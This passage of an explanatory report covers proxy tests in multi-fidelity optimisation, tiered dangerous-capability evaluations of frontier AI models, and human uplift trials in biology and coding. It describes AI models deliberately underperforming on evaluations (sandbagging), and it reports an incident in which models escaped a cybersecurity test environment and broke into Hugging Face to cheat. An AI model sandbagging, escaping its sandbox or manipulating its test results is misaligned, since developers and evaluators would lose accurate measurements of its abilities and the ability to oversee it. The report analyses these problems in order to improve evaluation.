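Zanjani Foumani and colleagues instead try to remove bad proxies before the search starts. They fit a statistical model to some initial results from every source, and the model places each source as a point on a map. The correlation between two sources at the same input is

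exp(−distance²),

so sources half a unit apart have a correlation of 0.78 and sources two units apart have one of 0.02. Zanjani Foumani and colleagues drop any proxy that lies far from the target on this map. On Borehole, they dropped two of the four proxies, including the most expensive, which was also the least accurate. An evaluator who had judged the proxies by price would have kept the wrong one.

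The search also scores cheap and expensive tests differently. A cheap test's score is only the part of expected improvement that rewards uncertainty, while an expensive test's score is its probability of beating the best expensive result so far. The search divides each score by the test's cost. It therefore uses cheap tests to explore, but a very promising input can justify an expensive test even at 1,000 times the cost. However, the cheap score is in the target's units and the expensive score is a probability, so changing the units can change which test the search chooses unless the evaluator standardizes the results first.

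On four mathematical test problems, this method found better answers than BoTorch's search and reached them at lower cost than searches without a proxy. Zanjani Foumani and colleagues also tried it on two materials problems. In one, the proxy was close to the target on the map, and the method beat the searches without a proxy. In the other, a search for hybrid perovskite crystals with low binding energy, both proxies were far from the target, and the method did no better than searches without them.

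Those two proxies cost one-third and two-thirds as much as an expensive test. At those prices, they would have needed an R² of at least 0.75 and 0.96, respectively, to be worth buying even for estimating an average.

Detecting a bad proxy also uses up part of the budget. For the crystals, the initial data took as much of it as 33 expensive tests. Zanjani Foumani and colleagues found that these data gave nearly the same map as the full dataset, but they don't guarantee that the search will find the best candidate. The map also summarizes each proxy with one correlation for all inputs, so a proxy could pass the check despite being wrong near the optimum, or fail it despite being accurate there.

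### Comparing ranks instead of values

A search can avoid some kinds of bias by using only the order of the results. *Adaptive multi-fidelity optimization with fast learning rates* (Fiegel, Gabillon and Valko, 2020) proposes such a method, Kometo. It divides the range of inputs into cells, tests one input in each, and subdivides the cells with the highest results. It compares results only with others at the same fidelity. At the end, it retests the best candidate from each fidelity at a higher fidelity and picks the winner.

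A proxy that always equals half the target plus 30 would do no harm here, because it puts the inputs in the right order. The method also allows small mistakes in the order. It formally requires that some increasing transformation of the proxy stay within a fixed distance of the target. If that distance is 3 points, the proxy can rank two inputs in the wrong order when their target values differ by up to 6.

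Fiegel and colleagues prove that Kometo's regret falls nearly as fast as any method's can, even though Kometo isn't given the size of the bias or the smoothness of the target. But the proof requires the bias to shrink as the evaluator spends more on each test, which is reasonable when spending more means training a model on more data. With one fixed proxy and an exact definitive study, the guaranteed rate is no better than that of a search that uses only definitive studies.

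In five experiments on test functions, Kometo clearly beat an earlier multi-fidelity method on three and narrowly lost on two. A method that used only expensive tests beat Kometo on two of the five, because these functions required many accurate results and Kometo had spent much of its budget on cheap tests.

### Agreement among the best candidates

*Transfer learning* is an alternative to Gaussian processes. One neural network learns from plentiful cheap data, and a second corrects its predictions using a few expensive results. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (July 2026) compares eleven such models with four Gaussian process models on nine tasks, including the five from Sabanza-Gil and colleagues.

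The standard Gaussian process model was the best of all fifteen on Branin. When the proxy was good, its final regret was 0.07, compared with 0.43 for the best transfer-learning model. But on the porous materials its regret was 6.55, compared with 0.41 for the best transfer-learning model. Transfer learning also did better on solvation energy, polarizability and a set of organic solar-cell materials. The solar-cell proxy had an R² of only 0.02, so the advantage on that task must come from modelling the molecules better, not from the proxy data.

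The study also tested a method with no model, which ranked all candidates by proxy score and ran expensive tests on the top ones. This worked almost perfectly for polarizability but left a regret of 4.52 for the porous materials, although R² was about 0.99 in both tasks. R² mostly reflects the ordinary candidates, and only 2 of the 608 porous materials come within 1% of the best, so a proxy can rank nearly all the materials correctly and still miss the two that the search is meant to find.

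To separate the two effects, the researchers built artificial proxies for polarizability, varying R² independently of the overlap between the proxy's top ten and the true top ten. Transfer learning's advantage over the standard Gaussian process grew as the overlap fell and hardly changed with R². Compared with the best Gaussian process variant, transfer learning had almost no advantage in final regret but still found good candidates sooner.

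On the porous materials, the standard Gaussian process did worse than the simple ranking, with a regret of 6.55 against 4.52. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because scoring all 608 materials with the proxy would use about 40 budget units at the rates in Sabanza-Gil and colleagues' study, more than their whole budget of 30. The result also conflicts with that study, in which a Gaussian process search brought the regret on this task close to zero. Part of the difference may be due to the newer study's fixed schedule of about 15 proxy tests for each definitive one. In Sabanza-Gil's search, the ratio was not fixed in advance and came out at about 4.

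More accurate error bars did not lead to better searches in this study. On the porous materials, using a transfer-learning model's uncertainty to guide exploration raised its regret from 0.88 to 6.13. On solvation energy and polarizability, however, one method of exploring by uncertainty helped all eleven transfer-learning models. Every model compared in the study uses the proxy, so the results can help an evaluator choose a model but not decide whether to buy the proxy.

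### Cheap partial tests of AI graders

In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) used cheap partial tests to find good *judges*, automatic graders that compare two answers and pick the better one. They combined seven open models, 80 prompts and several other settings into 4,480 possible judges, and measured how often each agreed with people's choices.

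They tested the judges in stages, as in a screening cascade. Each of the 4,480 judges evaluated 400 pairs of answers, the 1,200 most promising evaluated 1,200 pairs, and the best 400 evaluated 3,548 pairs. At each stage, they selected judges for both accuracy and low cost. This took about 4.7 million judgments, while testing every judge in full would have taken 15.9 million.

The staging therefore cut the cost by a factor of about three. The factor of a thousand in the title comes from Salinas and colleagues' estimate that their search cost about $2,000 and would have cost $2 million with the methods behind two well-known leaderboards. Most of that difference comes from other changes, such as checking judges against individual human choices instead of having each judge rank many models.

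A partial test of this kind avoids the main danger of a proxy. If the 400 pairs are a random sample of the full set, the partial score is an unbiased estimate of the full score, though a noisier one, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.8. A good judge may be eliminated by chance, but the partial test does not systematically favor a different judge than the full test would.

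If an evaluator wants a judge that ranks models correctly, the judge's agreement with people's individual choices is still a proxy. On new data, the largest selected judge agreed with people 49% of the time and the medium one 47%, compared with 33% for random guessing. But when the judges ranked 20 models, the medium judge's ranking correlated more closely with a ranking based on human votes, at 0.93 (standard error 0.05) compared with 0.86 (standard error 0.09) for the largest judge. Given these standard errors, the reversal may be due to chance.

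Evaluators could use partial tests in the same way for capability elicitation, trying many combinations of prompts and tools on a few tasks and running only the best on the full set. *Red-teaming*, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, is harder to speed up safely if an automatic grader is the proxy for expert review. A search that follows the grader's highest scores will tend to collect cases the grader overrates, and it will miss harmful answers that the grader scores low, so experts should review some low-scoring cases too.

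## How AI developers and evaluators tier their tests

AI developers and independent evaluators arrange their tests for dangerous capabilities much like a screening cascade. They start with automated benchmarks, which take days. Many add agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools to work through a long series of steps, for example to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden string of text. Expert red-teaming takes longer, because specialists have to probe what help the model gives with a harmful project. Human uplift studies are the most expensive tests, and few models go through one.

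SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons in a similar order. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from past failed weapons programmes about what help an attacker would need. Tests of a model on a computer come next, followed by uplift studies in real laboratories. Actual attacks and near misses rank highest, but even these might not settle the question, because investigators would have to show that the attackers would have failed without AI. SecureBio leaves demonstrations, such as a worrying chat transcript, out of the ranking because it sees them as a way to communicate evidence.

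This ranking shows how convincing each kind of evidence is. It doesn't include rules for when a benchmark score justifies paying for the next kind, so developers and evaluators have written their own.

### What sends a model to the next tier

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes its members' practices in general terms in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one company's policy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes a government evaluator's pilot scheme. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones.

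| Source | Test | What sends a model on | Number or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Benchmark comparison with earlier models | A score near a level of concern, or an unusually large rise | Mostly judgement, though many developers may set numbers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Tests of skills that attackers are thought to lack | The model can supply all of those skills | Judgement, often guided by expert scores |
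| AI Security Institute | Automated tests | A relevant improvement on the previous best model | Judgement |
| AI Security Institute | Manual testing and some red-teaming | A large jump in capability or a concerning finding | Judgement |
| OpenAI | Automated tests | A committee wants more evidence | A number flags the model, then judgement |
| METR | Cheap benchmarks | Any score that reaches its limit, or special training on biological data | Number |

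In the tiers described by the Frontier Model Forum, the benchmark comparison takes days, and the tests of missing skills take up to a couple of weeks. The top tier simulates a large part of an attack, for example by having novices attempt a safe version of the laboratory work with and without AI. The Forum notes that developers may prefer to escalate too many models rather than too few. But it considers these simulations too expensive to run on every model, and suggests using them periodically to assess the risk from AI models in general. Under that approach, studies take place on a schedule, regardless of how a particular model scores.

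The AI Security Institute also filters models before its automated tests begin, concentrating on those likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It predicts this roughly from the computing power used in training, and acknowledges that this could miss other risky systems. It chooses which risks to test for by how severe the harm could be and whether a government has special expertise. This has led it to test whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other things.

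The Institute's most thorough tier takes several weeks and can include a human uplift study. That is long enough for participants to write plans, but far too short for a trial like Active Site's. The Institute says it is an open question how far results from a cheap tier can substitute for results from a more expensive one. Answering it requires knowing how strongly the proxy correlates with the target, and when that correlation fails.

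OpenAI runs its automated tests on every new frontier model before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI defines two such levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

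The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If no score crosses its threshold, the committee may recommend no further action. Otherwise it can conclude that the model has reached the dangerous level, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. No score triggers a deep dive automatically, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the committee's recommendation. The framework doesn't include the threshold scores, so outsiders can't use it to check how close a model came to them.

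OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. It paused some of its work on Astra and ran more evaluations. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it concluded that the model was Critical. The second round of testing took less than four weeks, probably because testers can try a cyberattack on computers, while a comparable test of help with a virus needs people and a laboratory.

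OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. But by late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI had placed a second, cheaper model at the Critical level, still using the April 2025 definition.

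METR's template has the clearest numerical trigger. It leaves blanks for the developer to fill in a maximum score on each of several cheap benchmarks, and the developer has to begin more thorough evaluations once a model reaches any of these scores. The developer then repeats the thorough evaluations at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one evaluated.

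Because one high score is enough to send a model on to the more expensive tests, each added benchmark raises the chance of a false alarm. METR lists eight benchmarks as examples. If each had an independent 5% chance of flagging a harmless model, about a third of harmless models would go on to the more expensive tests.

Anthropic's published reports combine several kinds of test. The Frontier Model Forum cites the report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compared the model's answers to questions about bioweapons with those of people at different levels of expertise. The Claude 4 report also describes a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning bioweapons, according to McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests. Anthropic reported uplift results of this kind for both generations. A developer that can afford to repeat a trial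 for each major release doesn't need to wait for a benchmark score to trigger it, though McCaslin and colleagues caution that such a trial may be of limited value if outsiders can't examine its methods.

A trigger fixed in advance is harder to explain away when a release date is close. People using their judgement can respond to surprises that no benchmark covers, such as a new ability to interpret video of laboratory work, but at a developer those people work for the company that wants to release the model.

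### The argument for stopping at a low score

A developer who skips the expensive study after a low benchmark score is relying on four premises:

1. The benchmark tests a skill that the harm requires.
2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
3. The model did not underperform on purpose.
4. The threshold is low enough that a model scoring below it can't give dangerous help.

If all four are true, an uplift study would only confirm what the developer already knows.

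Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, so a model that fails a biology benchmark should fail at the harder task too. Critics often raise this difference as an objection to the benchmarks. It is a good reason to doubt that a high score means danger, but it makes a low score more reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues apply this reasoning in an invented example, where a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on multiple-choice troubleshooting questions will be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. If the model scores 60% or more, that is only minor evidence of the ability, and further tests are needed.

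A more serious objection to the first premise is that an attacker may not need the model for the skill being tested. Someone who can get troubleshooting advice from a colleague may want the model's help obtaining materials. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at thinking up new biological threats but still helps with other steps. An attacker could also combine two models that each fail a different test.

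Evaluators can define the attacker and test every skill that this attacker would need from a model. METR's template calls for tasks so basic to the dangerous capability that a model which can't do them very likely lacks it. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state who the attacker is, for example a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and about $15,000. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice and of a well-equipped organisation. A low score that shows a model is safe with novices therefore doesn't show that it is safe with experts, who may lack only one skill.

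The second premise, full elicitation, is hard to satisfy because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. To get closer to measuring the model's full ability, developers test a version that rarely refuses, give it the best available tools, and sometimes train it further on the dangerous subject. They can also require a safety margin and let each clearance expire after a set time. Expiry helps little if a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because the developer can't take them back.

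METR's template gives reference scores for BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols. GPT-4o scored 20%, OpenAI's later model o1 scored 33%, and the average expert scored 38.4%. The o1 score came from a version with safeguards, which may have refused some questions, so the gap of about five points would be a weak basis for clearing o1.

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in April 2025 that models did not yet seem to pose a significant risk of deliberately underperforming unprompted. It also thought that models had only a basic ability to manipulate their results, and only when told to. That second judgement is out of date. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Those models were trying to do well, not underperform,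 but the incident shows that a model may act on its own to change a test result.

OpenAI's framework offers two remedies for sandbagging. Testers can find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or they can assume a cautious upper limit on what the model would have scored if it had tried. But testers would probably have to base that limit on the model's general ability, which for a frontier model would usually put it above the danger threshold. The developer could then no longer clear the model on a low score.

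Developers often justify the threshold itself by pointing to the scores of human experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this assumes that novices don't pose an unacceptable risk while their AI-assisted ability is well below expert level. That could be wrong if a patient novice needs only decent advice and many attempts. The best way to check would be to run the benchmark and an uplift study on the same models and see which scores go with real uplift. The Forum recommends using such data where available, but very little exists. Without it, developers rely on expert opinion and a safety margin.

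The margin also has to allow for chance. Another of McCaslin and colleagues' examples is a test with 48 questions. If each answer is marked either right or wrong, the score of a model that would get 60% right in the long run has a standard error of 7 percentage points. To be 95% confident that a model's true rate is below 60%, the developer would need a score of roughly 48% or less.

The chances of error from all four premises add up. Suppose a model has a 10% probability of being dangerous before testing, and each premise has an independent 5% chance of failing in a way that lets a dangerous model score low. The benchmark then flags 0.95⁴, or 81%, of dangerous models. If 80% of harmless models score low, a model with a low score still has a 2.5% probability of being dangerous. If missing a dangerous model would cost $100 million, a perfect $1 million study is worth paying for when that probability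 is above 1%, as it is here. If each premise had only a 1% chance of failing, the probability would drop to about 0.5% and the developer could reasonably skip the study.

### When every model passes the first tier

Developers can use this argument only for models that score low, and fewer frontier models now do. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach the High threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 15 months later, treats all three models in a new family, including the smallest and cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

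A benchmark can stop working as a filter well before it is *saturated* (when the best models get nearly every question right). If the threshold is 60%, models that score 70%, 80% and 90% all go on to the next tier, even though the benchmark still distinguishes between them. Once every model passes, running the benchmark adds to the total cost without reducing the number of expensive studies.

Differences between scores are still useful. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a developer can approve a new model because it is about as capable as an earlier one that had adequate safeguards, provided the new model gets the same safeguards. When a benchmark nears saturation, evaluators can run its replacement on some of the same models, which SecureBio says gives an unbroken record of progress. However, a developer can't use a comparison with earlier models to approve one that is more capable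 than all of them, and frontier developers often want to release such models.

METR's template gives the frontier of early 2024 as an example of a safe reference point. A developer that updated this to the frontier of 2026 would be comparing its model with ones that OpenAI already treats as High, so being behind the frontier would no longer be evidence of safety.

One response is to write harder benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues describe how OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, since a novice in a laboratory has no list of answers to choose from.

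But a harder benchmark can only rule out danger if the harm requires the harder skill. If question writers keep raising the difficulty until the best models fail, they might end up asking for a redesigned pathogen genome. A novice can reproduce a known virus without redesigning it, so a model that fails this test could still be dangerous in a novice's hands. The hypothetical 60% threshold was convincing because the test was easier than the real task, and each increase in difficulty weakens that reasoning.

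Hard, realistic tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous. SecureBio considers redesigning an actual pathogen genome a much more convincing test than a multiple-choice exam in college virology. It also points out that the evaluator may have to keep such a test entirely private, which leaves outsiders less able to check it.

The other response is to act on the proxy alone and add safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the first of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

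The Frontier Model Forum says that once a model can supply all the skills attackers are thought to lack, developers may either add safeguards or test further. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. METR's template is stricter, requiring safeguards or a halt to development and deployment whenever the developer can't find reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. This shifts the burden of proof from critics to the developer, who must show that a model is safe enough to release without safeguards.

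Precautions have drawbacks. According to Constantin, OpenAI now requires monitoring for dangerous actions by its most capable models when it trains them by reinforcement learning (trial and error), and this adds about 20% to the computing cost. Safeguards against biological misuse may need less computing power, but they can block legitimate questions from biologists. A developer that acts on the proxy alone also has no measurement of how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed.

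### When a definitive study is worth nothing

The value of a definitive study to a decision is how much better the outcome is expected to be if the developer chooses after seeing the result instead of before. That value is zero if the developer would make the same choice whatever the study found.

Suppose a model has a 30% probability of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause $1 billion of harm on average. Safeguards cost $20 million and prevent 90% of that harm. The expected cost of release is then $300 million without safeguards and $50 million with them, so the developer should add them.

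A perfect study would save the developer the $20 million cost of safeguards if the model is harmless. The model has a 70% chance of being harmless, so the study would be worth 0.7 × $20 million, or $14 million, if its result arrived before the decision.

Suppose the study detects only 80% of dangerous models and correctly clears 90% of harmless ones. A reassuring result then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to 8.7%. Safeguards are worth their cost at any probability above 2.2%, so the developer should add them whatever the result, and the study has no value for this decision. It would have to detect more than 95% of dangerous models before a reassuring result could justify leaving out the safeguards. If it detected 98%, it would be worth about $7 million.

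Real uplift studies may well fall short of this. SecureBio warns that a study with the wrong participants, too little time or a control group that uses AI anyway could find no effect because its design couldn't detect one. The Frontier Model Forum also advises caution about negative results. A developer who shares these doubts, and who thinks missing a danger would be catastrophic, may have little reason to commission a study just to decide whether to add safeguards.

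Timing also makes the study less useful. In a comment on SecureBio's essay, a reader points out that a finding of uplift should remain valid for later models, assuming that models only become more capable. A finding of no uplift applies only to the models in the study, yet it is the one that could change the decision of a developer that already has safeguards. By the time it arrives, the developer may be deciding about a newer model.

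The same study can be valuable for other decisions. A developer that has already chosen to add safeguards must still decide how strong they should be. The Frontier Model Forum notes that simulated attacks can help determine whether proposed safeguards are adequate. If a study found a tenfold increase in novices' success instead of a slight one, the developer might train the model to refuse and also restrict access to verified users.

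A study can also improve the cheap tests that developers use on later models. SecureBio proposes recording how participants use AI, identifying the laboratory mistakes that the AI failed to prevent, and checking whether benchmark questions about the same methods reveal the same weaknesses. It calls benchmark results that track real uplift "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements used to predict whether a vaccine will protect people. If such correlates exist, a few good trials could support a much larger number of cheap tests.

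## What human uplift studies show about the benchmarks

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 novices with access to AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The core sequence was three tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. The AI group could use leading models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the safety filters that developers normally add. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the researchers chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks.

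Those benchmarks gave a very different impression of the models' abilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The disagreement has at least four possible explanations. The trial may have been too small to detect a real effect, or the participants may have used the models poorly. Laboratory work may depend on skills that the benchmarks don't test, or the benchmarks may overstate the models' ability even at the skills they do test.

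### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives an uplift ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet-only rate was exactly 6.6%, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. "No significant difference" here means that the data are compatible with a ratio of 2 as well as a ratio of 1. If three more of the 77 people with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.4.

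The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large if it existed. At the 6.6% rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. By their planning method, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power would take about 350 people per group.

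A separate group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The second prediction is well above the trial's 95% interval for the AI group's success rate, which runs from about 2% to 13%. The group greatly underestimated how hard the tasks were, but may still have been right about how much AI helps, because the ratio of its predictions, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval for that ratio.

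Most participants failed the core sequence, so it provided little information, but other outcomes provided more. In the cell culture task, where participants had to keep cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets ahead early is likely to stay ahead at the later steps.

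After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. For a typical task, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true ratio is above 1. Gains of this size could compound over a longer project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.7. The gains don't seem to have compounded in this trial, since the same model estimates a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence.

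Vaccaro and colleagues recommend *equivalence testing* for results like these. The evaluator decides in advance how much uplift would be dangerous, then claims safety only if the interval excludes an uplift that large. Active Site's trial can exclude a fivefold gain but not a doubling, so whether it was too small depends on the decision it informs.

### The same models on a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Many of the models were also used in Active Site's trial. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with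 AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

The closest laboratory comparison is the cell culture task, where enough people succeeded to give a fairly precise result. The odds ratio was about 1.8, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.5. Odds are fairer to compare than success rates here because 55% of people succeeded without AI, so no amount of help could have doubled that rate. The two intervals overlap slightly, so chance could account for part of the gap, but it is more likely that the same models help novices more with written problems than with lab work.

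In the computer study, ten people did all the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, so the result depends heavily on who those ten were. Some participants had experience writing prompts or testing language models, which probably made them better at using AI than the average novice.

Even so, novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. On one molecular biology test, the novices scored 25% and the models 49%. Both scored 41% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. The novices' scores therefore ranged from about half to 1.3 times the models' scores. Because this proxy bias varies from task to task, an evaluator can't correct for it by multiplying every benchmark score by the same number.

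These results support the idea that people used the models poorly. Active Site's data are harder to interpret. In its trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong in an experiment. Heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at cell culture, which the researchers treat as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is also too wide to rule out a substantial benefit.

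There is also evidence that the benchmarks and the uplift studies measure different things. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video teaches manual skills better than text. Experts wrote many of the benchmark questions in technical language, and a novice may not know enough to ask such a question or to notice a wrong answer.

In the computer study, AI made no clear difference on a long virology task for which every novice received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper had already given novices most of what AI would have helped them find. However, errors in running the task make the result less reliable.

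The models also made their own mistakes, often recommending the wrong materials for the laboratory task with the most demanding design work. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at a similar rate. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their scores on benchmarks of the same kind of work. Either the benchmarks overstated the models' ability, or the novices failed to draw it out. To test this, an expert could rewrite questions from the chat logs with all the relevant details and give them to the same model. If it answered correctly, the problem would be how the novices asked; otherwise, it would be the benchmarks.

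AI developers' own trials mostly measure written plans. Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 for a task about reconstructing a virus. The ratios were 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. All three lie within Active Site's interval for a typical laboratory task, so the two sets of results may not conflict. The ratios rise with each newer model, as benchmark scores usually do, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no sample size for this trial, and three models are too few to establish a correlation.

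A ratio of written scores also differs from a ratio of success rates. If a plan's score rises from 40% to 80%, the ratio is 2, but even the better plan may not work. Written trials do cover some steps that Active Site's study left out. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to set one up or obtain supplies. In Anthropic's earlier trial on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.5, the highest on the list. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's acquisition trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model.

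### A trial with experienced programmers

The results of a trial of AI coding tools differed even more sharply from expectations. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. METR later repeated the trial with newer tools.

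| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |
| Measured from August 2025, returning programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

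The first trial was too small to represent programmers in general, but its size doesn't explain the slowdown. Each programmer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences between people largely cancelled out, and the confidence interval for the slowdown excludes zero. Most of the programmers had never used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount.

A better explanation is that the benchmarks and the study measured different things. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of these tasks right but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that only tests whether the code works would count many of these attempts as successes, but a programmer would still have to finish the work before the project would accept it. The programmers in the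 study accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown might not occur in a small new project or with unfamiliar code.

The programmers' forecasts also show that a proxy can correlate well with a target and still fail to predict the effect that matters. Their predictions of how long each task would take with AI correlated with the actual times at 0.64, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI would save time.

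### How a trial ages

Active Site's participants started work on 26 June 2025. The AI group got GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended, so the treatment changed during the trial. By the time Active Site published its paper in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. No laboratory trial using models released in 2026 appears to have been published. Reflection's comparison of Beam and Kimi K3 used newer models but scored only written plans.

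The change in METR's results suggests that a finding can go out of date quickly. For programmers who took part in both trials, the estimate moved from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup, although only 10 of the original 16 returned. METR (2026) considers a speedup likely but regards the new data as very weak evidence of its size.

One reason is that fewer programmers were willing to work without AI. Some refused to join the second trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

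Holding back tasks in this way makes the measured benefit of AI too small. Suppose AI halves the time for 40% of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the average saving is 20%. If the programmer then holds back half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the average saving on the remaining tasks falls to 12.5%. The bias grows as AI improves, because people become more reluctant to work without it. A larger trial with the same design would give a more precise estimate but would not remove the bias.

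METR is considering several changes, including shorter trials with higher pay and tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Programmers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power.

Laboratory trials are less exposed to this problem for now, since novices have no established way of working with AI in a laboratory. Active Site blocked AI tools on its network, and only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI for the study. A block like this will become harder to maintain as companies build AI into search engines and other ordinary tools, and less realistic because few people outside the laboratory will still work without AI.

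Trials may also get more expensive. METR (2026) notes in a later survey report that as AI speeds up a task, the extra work of doing it without AI grows, and researchers have to pay for it. The cost ratio k then falls, which makes a proxy more attractive if it still tracks the target.

### Correlates of uplift

Researchers who can't repeat a trial for every model could use one trial to calibrate a cheaper measurement, then repeat only that measurement. METR's work with programmers shows what this might involve. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast, which corresponds to 67% less time per task. In METR's early 2025 trial, programmers had overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. Subtracting that overestimate from the survey figure leaves a time saving of 27%, which means working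 about 1.4 times as fast.

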